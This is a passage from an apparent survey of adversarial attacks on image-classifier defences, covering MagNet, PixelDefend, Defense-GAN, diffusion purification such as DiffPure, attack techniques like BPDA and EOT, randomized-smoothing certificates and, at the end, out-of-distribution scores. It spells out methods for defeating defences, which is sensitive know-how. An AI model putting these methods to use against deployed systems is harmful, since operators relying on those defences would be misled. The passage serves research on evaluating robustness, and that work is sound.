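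Meng and Chen themselves reported that accuracy fell to about 0% when the attacker also knew the autoencoder. They responded by training eight different autoencoders and choosing one at random at test time, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. When the attacker targeted one of the eight, accuracy was between 80% and 82%. This is what random choice should produce, because the defender gets almost nothing right the one time in eight that it picks the targeted autoencoder and about 92.5% right otherwise, which averages 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack on several autoencoders at once.

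Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did exactly that. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for one perturbation that would work against all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

The first sum is low when the classifier assigns the attacker's target class to the output of every reformer Rⱼ. The second penalises any detector score Dⱼ above its threshold τⱼ. These thresholds were stricter than the defender's, which gave the attack some margin. The resulting images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, which the attack had never used.

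The same work covers APE-GAN, a defence by Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017). A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. APE-GAN's generator takes in an adversarial image and must produce one that looks clean. Shen and colleagues reported that the defence resisted five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

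The generator is an ordinary differentiable network, so Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by running the existing attack on the generator and classifier as a single network. The next table gives their results for both defences. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error.

| Defence and dataset | Attack success | Average ℓ₂ change, undefended | Average ℓ₂ change, defended |
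| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MagNet, MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 the average change was still within the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. APE-GAN's cleaning step helped the attacker. In one comparison, the adversarial images were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away.

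*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective against an attack that keeps the ℓ₁ norm of the perturbation (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) small, even if the attacker is unaware of MagNet.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, model the data with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

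p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend reports that adversarial images have lower probability than clean ones and concludes that classifiers fail on them because training never covered such images. However, random noise also lowered the probability and did far less harm. With pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, random noise reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92% to 87%, while a ten-step version of FGSM reduced it to 0%. Low probability alone therefore does not explain the errors.

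PixelDefend cleans an image one colour value at a time, row by row. It replaces each value with the most likely value within 16 steps of it, according to the PixelCNN and given the values already cleaned. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 104 to 136. The range is deliberately wider than the attacker's budget of 8, so the attack and the cleaning together can move a value up to 24 steps from the original.

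Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend gave a normally trained network 46% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training on FGSM examples gave up to 70%, compared with 32% for adversarial training on the many-step attack without PixelDefend. The 70% version uses a probability threshold to decide which images to clean, and the researchers chose that threshold with the likely attacks in mind.

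All these attacks targeted the bare classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by chaining all the cleaning steps into one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computation for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the full system are hard to find, though they released their code and invited others to attack the system. But an attack that leaves every image unchanged has not worked, so it is no evidence about whether adversarial examples exist.

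### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues avoided the deep chain with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the cleaning step and f the classifier, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). Cleaning is supposed to change an image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and g behaves roughly like the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attack repeats four steps:

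1. Clean the current image with the real defence to get u = g(x_t).
2. Compute the classifier's loss at u and its gradient with respect to u.
3. Use this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x_t.
4. Take a step from x_t, not from u, and return to the permitted budget: x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ᵤL(u)) ).

Suppose g rounds a number to the nearest tenth and the loss is g(x)². At x = 0.34, the true derivative of the loss is 0 because small changes in x do not affect the rounded value. BPDA gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the attacker correctly increases x. Once x passes 0.35, the rounded value jumps to 0.4 and the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

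If the identity is a poor approximation, the attacker can use any differentiable function that resembles g. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. The attack must still run the real defence in step 1. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation in that step, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, where Song and colleagues had reported 46%. In the same tests, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no further robustness. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of the PixelCNN than the original defence had, because a trained copy was available, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

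### Defense-GAN and imperfect projection

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a GAN whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The images that G can produce form the learned manifold. To classify an image x, the defence looks for the closest of these images by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖²

over z. It takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points and gives the best result to the classifier.

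Samangouei and colleagues reported between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under three white-box attacks. Several of their own results should have raised doubts, because they suggest that the defence's long search was blocking the attacker's gradients. One of the three attacks was Carlini-Wagner with no limit on the size of the change, which should defeat any classifier. For one network, accuracy was 98.8% under white-box FGSM but only 91.4% to 93.1% when the attacker ran FGSM on a substitute network, so the attacker with more information did worse. Using 200 search steps instead of 25 made white-box FGSM weaker, but accuracy against the substitute attack started to fall beyond a certain number of steps.

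Athalye and colleagues carried out two separate attacks, and it is easy to confuse their results. The first assumes that the defence always finds the closest image on the generator's manifold. Such a perfect projection would return any image G(z) unchanged, so the attacker only needs a z for which G(z) is close to x and misclassified. They searched for it by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

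where the loss ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. The search succeeded for every image, with an average ℓ₂ change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended network. Adversarial examples therefore exist on the generator's own manifold, and better projection alone would not have saved the defence.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search usually stops close to the right z but not exactly at it, and the slightly different image often gets the correct label. For the second attack, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on Defense-GAN itself, which left it with 55% accuracy. They add that the principle behind the defence has 0% accuracy, so its remaining robustness came from the imprecision of its search.

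A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that removed most of this advantage. The attack also searches for an adversarial image G(z) on the manifold, but adds random noise to it and averages the loss over 100 draws at each step. The noise imitates the imprecision of the defence's search, so the attack favours images that remain misclassified when that search is slightly inaccurate. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used for the defence, and to 5% with the original settings.

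The perturbation budget in these tests was large. Athalye and colleagues divide ℓ₂ distances by the number of pixels, so their limit of 0.0051 corresponds to an ordinary ℓ₂ distance of 4.0 on MNIST. *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) reports that attacked digits start to look different to people at a distance of about 2. Some of the images that fooled Defense-GAN may therefore resemble another digit, in which case the 3% overstates the damage. The budget is still fair because the original claim set no ℓ₂ limit, and the idealised attack made a much smaller average change of 2.1.

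### Adversarial training on the manifold

If adversarial examples exist on the generator's manifold, a defender can train on them. The Robust Manifold Defense does this with what Jalal and colleagues call the overpowered attack, which looks for two generated images that are close together but get different labels.

Suppose a natural image x and an attacked version x′ are at most ε apart, and each is within η of an image the generator can produce. By the triangle inequality, those two generated images are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same label to every pair of generated images that close together, no attack of size ε can change the label of the projected image, even if the projection is imprecise. A poor generator makes this condition harder to meet, because it requires a larger η and the classifier must then give the same label to images that are farther apart.

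In practice, the attack finds only some of the bad pairs. On MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. They repeatedly found 50 bad pairs, took one training step to make the network's outputs on each pair more similar, and returned to ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. The table gives accuracy under PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

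| ℓ₂ budget and PGD steps | Adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The last two rows are a reason for suspicion, although Jalal and colleagues present them as a strength. Raising the perturbation budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the accuracy of the other two networks by 14 and 22 points, but that of the new one by only about 1 point. At 2.5, some digits should be hard even for a person to read. The reported tests include no gradient-free attack and no loss designed to cope with very confident networks, so PGD may have got stuck.

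In a second experiment, using photographs of faces, the overpowered attack found pairs that a gender classifier labelled differently in 57% of valid cases. Training on such pairs from the manifold reduced the rate to 22%, so errors remained even on images the generator could produce.

### Templates for small patches

Nandy and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to generators that could not capture the whole manifold and classifiers that remained as fragile as before. Their defence, RBF-CNN, models only patches of 3 × 3 pixels. It learns 24 template patches for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10, then rebuilds every patch of an input as a weighted mixture of these templates with some random noise. A network trained on rebuilt images classifies the result, averaging over ten runs.

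The Approximate Manifold Defense has two versions. One trains only on clean images. The other adds random noise and, later in training, applies stored PGD perturbations to randomly chosen images. Despite the method's name, neither version trains on adversarial examples from the manifold. The ℓ∞ budget in the table is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, clean training | MNIST, noisy training | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, noisy training |
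| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| White-box PGD | 78.3% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| PGD on an undefended network | 39.6% | 90.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 83.1% | 91.1% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| BPDA with averaging | 39.4% | 88.4% | 47.2% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy for each version of RBF-CNN is about 46%, slightly above the 44.7% that Nandy and colleagues list for adversarial training. The noisy version also needed about a seventh of the training time. If these numbers were right, RBF-CNN would be the most successful defence in this group.

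On MNIST, PGD examples made for an undefended network did far more damage to the clean-trained version of the defence than white-box PGD did. The adaptive attack, which combines BPDA with averaging over the noise, was only 0.2 points better than these transferred examples, so a stronger attack could probably find more errors.

The other reason is the random noise. When Nandy and colleagues switched it off for the noisy-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 46.2% to 20.9%. This attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so its images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct prediction. An obvious next step is to push the attack's images further past the boundary and average its gradients over the noise. The published tests average over noise only in the BPDA attack. Nandy and colleagues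 also argue that the network's gradients look meaningful to people, which they take as proof that the gradients are not masked. But the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a similar property, and attacks still broke it.

The most prominent re-evaluations did not cover the Robust Manifold Defense or RBF-CNN. Athalye and colleagues mention an early version of the Robust Manifold Defense but say they did not evaluate its adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences in 2020, but neither of these two was among them.

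### Lessons from thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke the thirteen defences they studied using only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that the remaining problem is how adaptive evaluations are carried out. They draw six specific lessons and, as a general rule, recommend starting with the simplest attack and adding complexity only if it fails.

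| Lesson | Defences that illustrate it |
| --- | --- |
| Attack the whole defence, including any step that processes the image first | 7 |
| Find the few components that matter and target them | 6 |
| Change the attacker's objective if another one is easier to optimise | 6 |
| Use a loss that reliably measures how close the attack is to success | 5 |
| Try several optimisation methods, including gradient-free ones | 5 |
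| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

The earlier attacks on projection defences followed several of these rules. APE-GAN failed once the attack included its generator. Searching over z instead of over pixels changed the objective and made Defense-GAN's manifold easy to attack. The choice of loss matters against MagNet because an attack optimised only to change the label may produce an image that the detectors reject. The extra loss term for the detectors fixes this.

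Tramèr and colleagues say that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences and that designing such attacks can't be fully automated. A new projection defence therefore needs its own attack, even if it survives BPDA, because the identity may be a bad approximation of that particular projection. They also accept that some versions of the ideas behind the defences may improve robustness.

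Not all later papers take these results into account. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original conclusion that Defense-GAN is consistently effective against different attacks, seven years after Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 55%. By contrast, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits the work on the Robust Manifold Defense with breaking Defense-GAN.

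Nandy and colleagues name one projection defence that had survived attack. This 2019 method by Schott and colleagues fits a separate generative model to each class and picks the class whose model best matches the image. They list it at 78% on MNIST, a dataset simple enough for such models to represent well. Later researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate far more realistic photographs.

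## Adaptive attacks on purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presented DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels the result. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than that of the adversarially trained networks of the time. Later attacks cut that accuracy by about a third, and by about three quarters when the attacker could submit each image ten times.

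### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first moves the input x forward to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · n.

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly use t* = 0.1, where α is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and each pixel value, which these models scale to between −1 and 1, receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.

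The model then denoises the image back to time 0, typically in about 100 steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image. Subtracting part of this estimate moves the image along the score, the gradient of the log probability density, towards images that are more common in the training data. The standard version also adds a little new noise at every step.

At 8/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.063 on this scale, so the added noise is about five times as large. But because the noise is random, little of it falls along the direction of the attack. Along that direction, a full-budget perturbation is about ten times as large as the noise. The noise therefore can't hide the attack by itself, and the denoiser has to remove it.

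A larger t* adds more noise to the image. Nie and colleagues prove that this makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but the noise also destroys the features that identify the class. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They also prove that the distance between the purified image and the original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two positive terms that grow with t*. Because this limit is always larger than the perturbation itself, it cannot show that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

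DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Nie and colleagues measured the accuracy under attack on 512 of the test images. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24% under attack. DiffPure also needs no training against a particular attack. In a separate test, it kept about 70% accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks, while a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 49.0% under ℓ∞ and 19.2% under ℓ₂.

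One of their own comparisons suggested that randomness was important. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, using the same diffusion model, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 39.86%.

### Gradients through a long random computation

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through all the denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. BPDA avoids this by treating the purifier as the identity function, but DiffPure still had 81.40% accuracy under this attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the identity being a poor approximation, since diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

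Researchers have used three other ways of getting the gradient:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, for example 10 instead of 100, so that ordinary differentiation fits in memory. The attacker uses it only to find the perturbation and tests the result on the full defence.
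- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives exact gradients but takes longer.

Randomness is a separate obstacle, because each run of the purifier φ gives a different gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over N runs with independent noise:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(φᵢ(x)), y).

A strong attack with 200 PGD steps, 20 purification runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run needs 400,000 forward passes through the denoiser for a single image, plus the backward passes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such an attack on 1,024 larger images took about a week on eight graphics cards. Most evaluations therefore use only a few hundred test images, which leaves a sampling error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

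### Successive re-evaluations

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure with PGD, EOT and a surrogate process. This reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when they computed gradients with the adjoint method. AutoAttack, the standard test, was much weaker than PGD with EOT and left accuracy at 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024) confirmed the lowest figure with full gradients.

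Both evaluations purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. But an attacker trying to pass a spam filter or a login check can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore purified each image ten times and counted it as robust only if all ten results were correct. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used the same rule after correcting errors in earlier gradient code, and also tested majority voting over ten purifications as a defence.

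All the results in this table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although the classifiers and test images differ.

| Evaluation | Attack | An image counts as robust if | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | one run is correct | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | one run is correct | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT, full gradients | one run is correct | 45.83% |
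| Liu and colleagues | PGD with EOT | one run is correct | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | one run is correct | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | most of ten runs are correct | 39.45% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | all ten runs are correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | all ten runs are correct | 17.19% |

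The four later results for a single run agree to within about 3 points, which is roughly the sampling error, so DiffPure's accuracy against an attacker with one attempt is probably a little below 50%. Kassis and colleagues describe their 48.05% as a large drop from an earlier 62.11%, but in the table by Liu and colleagues, 62.11% is the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a retrained diffusion model.

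DiffPure sometimes mislabels clean images too, so its ten-run accuracy under attack should be compared with its ten-run accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues found that, without any attack, all ten runs were correct for only 76.56% of images, while the average run was correct for 90.98%. The fall from about 77% to about 20% under attack is still severe. The remaining robustness also depends on the image. If every attacked image had an independent 48% chance of being classified correctly in each run, fewer than one in a thousand would be classified correctly in all ten, rather than about 20%.

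The original ℓ₂ result has held up better. At the usual budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% accuracy for one run, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues reported. DiffHammer lowered average accuracy to 74.49%, but only 41.41% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

### Does averaging weaken the attack?

Wang and colleagues argue that EOT wastes effort on DiffPure. Suppose half of the purifier's runs are vulnerable to one perturbation and half to a very different one. The average gradient then points somewhere in between and may fool neither half. DiffHammer tries to avoid this problem by repeating four steps:

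1. Purify the current image ten times, and compute the gradient of the loss at each purified image.
2. Use these gradients to estimate which runs a single perturbation could fool together, and give those runs more weight.
3. Combine the weighted gradients and pass the result back through one representative run, which takes about a tenth of the computation.
4. Update the perturbation, then use the next ten runs both to test it and to plan the following step.

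With this method, the average run classified 42.54% of images correctly, compared with 52.73% under PGD with ordinary averaging. But Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient code applied gradients meant for large denoising steps to images from small ones. After they corrected this, DiffPure's majority vote was correct on only three fewer images out of 256 under DiffHammer than under AutoAttack. On GDMP, a related purifier that steers denoising with the original image, accuracy was 25.39% under DiffHammer and 16.8% under AutoAttack. Accurate gradients seem to matter more than selecting particular runs.

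Missing gradients also explain the robust accuracy of over 92% originally reported for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide denoising. The original attack ignored the gradient through the guidance, which was the only path from the input to the output. Kassis and colleagues restored that path and evaluated each image over 128 runs. For one of the two classifiers, they measured 25.78% robust accuracy under majority voting, and only 2.73% of images were classified correctly in every run.

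Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem that an adaptive attack targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, in effect changing the diffusion model's weights. However, the attacker changes only the input, not the weights. The proof shows that the attack shifts the distribution of purified images towards ones the classifier gets wrong, as does an attack on any purifier placed before a fixed classifier. It does not show whether those images lie off the data manifold or are natural-looking images that the classifier mislabels.

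### Comparison with adversarial training

Even when the attacker has only one attempt, DiffPure scores below the 53.4% average of the adversarially trained RobustBench models and far below the best of them, which scores 73.71%. Most of these models are deterministic, so resubmitting an image gives the attacker no further chances.

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Wang and colleagues tested this with repeated runs on two such classifiers, AWP and TRADES. The table gives the lowest accuracy across their four attacks.

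| Classifier | Without purification | With DiffPure, average run | With DiffPure, all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWP | 60.0% | 51.75% | 35.15% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 49.27% | 31.82% |

Purification made both classifiers less robust. One likely reason is that they had learned to handle small perturbations of natural images, not the changes a purifier makes.

Training the purifier itself on adversarial examples works better. Liu and colleagues searched for perturbations that survive denoising and fool a classifier, then trained the diffusion model to remove them. Under 200-step PGD with EOT, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. The purifier also helped classifiers not used in its training. However, this approach loses some of the method's original appeal, which was that the diffusion model needed no training on attacks.

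Recent work has adopted stricter tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates purifiers with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step, because AutoAttack overestimates their robustness. *TARO* (2026) also uses an attack by Kassis and colleagues that changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the perturbation harder to remove as noise. This attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, and that of DiffPure combined with an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78%. It limits perturbations by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so these results are not comparable with those at 8/255.

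Simpler forms of purification are also weaker against attackers who know the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests agents that read screenshots of online shops. When the attacker learned which transformation the agent applied, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

### Manifold, randomness and noise level

CIFAR-10 measurements by Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, conflict with the original explanation that DiffPure returns an attacked image to the data manifold, close to where it started. The average ℓ₂ distance from the original image was 1.08 after the attack and 3.64 after purification. A perfect projection onto the manifold would leave an image at most twice as far from the original as the attack did, or about 2.2, so DiffPure does not simply find the nearest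 natural image.

Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly, the results lay an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the random numbers, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs from an average radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier therefore moves the image to a random place nearby but compresses small differences between inputs.

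To separate the two effects, Liu and Wei gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. Accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under PGD without this knowledge and 59.3% with EOT. Liu and colleagues had already run a similar test on two samplers. The sampler with random denoising steps kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise from both the forward and reverse processes. The other sampler, which is deterministic after the first noising step, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise from that step.

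Liu and Wei go too far in calling the lost robustness gradient masking, because randomness gives real protection against a single attempt. If a defender draws fresh random numbers for each input, an attacker who cannot predict them has to find a perturbation that works for many draws. This protection weakens with repeated attempts and disappears if the random seed leaks.

The robustness that remains when the random numbers are known depends strongly on the noise level. In the next table, "compression" is the fraction of a small random change that survives purification. The last two columns come from a version that skips the forward noise and only runs the denoising steps.

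| Steps, out of 1,000 | Compression | Accuracy under attack | Compression, denoising only | Accuracy, denoising only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% | 0.36 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% | 0.25 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% | 0.20 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% | 0.18 | 43.0% |

The version without forward noise was more robust at every level, which is evidence against the idea that the added noise removes the attack. The noise seems mainly to make the result unpredictable, while the denoiser does the compressing.

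Compression also predicts the accuracy fairly well. At 100 steps, a purifier that leaves 0.23 of a change should reduce an 8/255 attack to about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei used the bare classifier's accuracy under attacks of that reduced size to predict 26.0% accuracy with the purifier, close to the measured 23.7%. For the denoising-only version they predicted 40.9%, which was 6 points too high. Compression measured on random changes probably overstates the protection, since an attacker can choose directions that the purifier compresses less.

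The data manifold matters because denoising shrinks changes that are rare in natural images more than common ones. In the simplest case, where the data follow a Gaussian distribution, one denoising step of size h multiplies a change by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. If h is 0.008, a change along a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its size, while one along a direction with variance 0.01 keeps only 20%. Liu and Wei extend this argument to real diffusion models, but there they define off-manifold directions as those in which the score changes fastest. The model compresses changes in these directions most, so the claim that it mainly compresses off-manifold changes is partly true by definition.

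The learned manifold provides some real robustness, and the number of denoising steps controls how much. Randomness accounts for much of the remaining measured robustness, including more than half of the 59.3% under EOT.

### Certified robustness from the same denoisers

Randomized smoothing turns random noise into a guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p. No attack with an ℓ₂ length below

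R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the result, where Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. An attack of length r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the region that loses the most is a half-space facing directly away from the shift. It still contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the shifted cloud, which is above one half as long as r is less than R. The proof uses no gradients and assumes nothing about how the attacker finds the perturbation, so the guarantee holds for every attack shorter than R.

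An ordinary classifier is inaccurate on noisy images, which makes p small. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), a standard 34-layer ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of only 2% at radius 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* addressed this by training a denoiser and placing it before the classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and others replaced the denoiser with an existing diffusion model. They estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image. Because p is estimated, the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

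*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second vote on slightly noisy versions of each denoised image. The table shows its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| ℓ₂ radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 36.4% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 21.6% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 14.6% |

The zeros come from the method, not from an attack. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the estimate of p gives a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on clean images.

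An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 has an ℓ₂ norm of at most 1.74, so the last row also covers every attack within the usual ℓ∞ budget. The certified accuracy of 14.6% is far below the 73.71% of the best RobustBench model. However, it is a lower bound for every attack within the radius, whereas a better attack could reduce the RobustBench figure.

DiffPure adds too little noise for such a guarantee. At t* = 0.1, the noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on this pixel scale, which limits the certified radius to about 0.65 even with 100,000 unanimous votes. Majority voting over ten runs gives no useful certificate at 8/255.

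The proof does not depend on the data manifold, so it would hold even if the denoiser were useless. A better model of natural images makes the classifier's votes more consistent, which increases the certified radius. Later work therefore adapts the classifier to the denoiser's errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the difference between denoised and natural images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) updates only 1% of an ImageNet classifier's parameters and raises certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel value of a standard ImageNet input by 4/255 has an ℓ₂ length of about 6.1, so even a certificate at radius 2.0 covers only a small part of the usual ℓ∞ threat model.

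## Benchmark results for out-of-distribution detection with hyperbolic and other geometric scores

Hyperbolic space might help with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection even if it does little against adversarial examples, because OOD benchmarks contain no attacker. Hyperbolic networks often perform better on these benchmarks than matching Euclidean ones, but the gain depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images and on the detection score. Some comparisons also give the hyperbolic network extra information about the classes.

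### Four geometric methods

A geometric score measures how far an image's feature vector z lies from the features of the training images. The main methods differ in how they measure this distance.

The Mahalanobis distance compares z with the mean μ_k of each class and measures each direction in units of its usual spread:

M(z)² = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their class means. In *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024) use a simpler version with a single mean for all classes, which had worked best in earlier tests.

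Nearest-neighbour detection doesn't model the classes at all. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from z to the k-th closest training vector:

D_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the principal subspace, which contains the directions in which training features vary most. It then measures the part of z outside that subspace:

r(z) = ‖z − Pz‖,

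where P projects onto the subspace. ViM multiplies r by a constant that makes it comparable in size to the network's class scores, then treats it as the score of an extra class, "none of the above". The softmax probability of that class says how unfamiliar the image is.

CIDER mainly changes the training. It places the features and one prototype per class on a sphere of radius 1 and minimises

−log( exp(z·μ_y/τ) / Σ_k exp(z·μ_k/τ) ),

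where y is the correct class and τ is a temperature. A second term pushes the prototypes apart. An unfamiliar image should then land between prototypes, where nearest-neighbour detection can find it.

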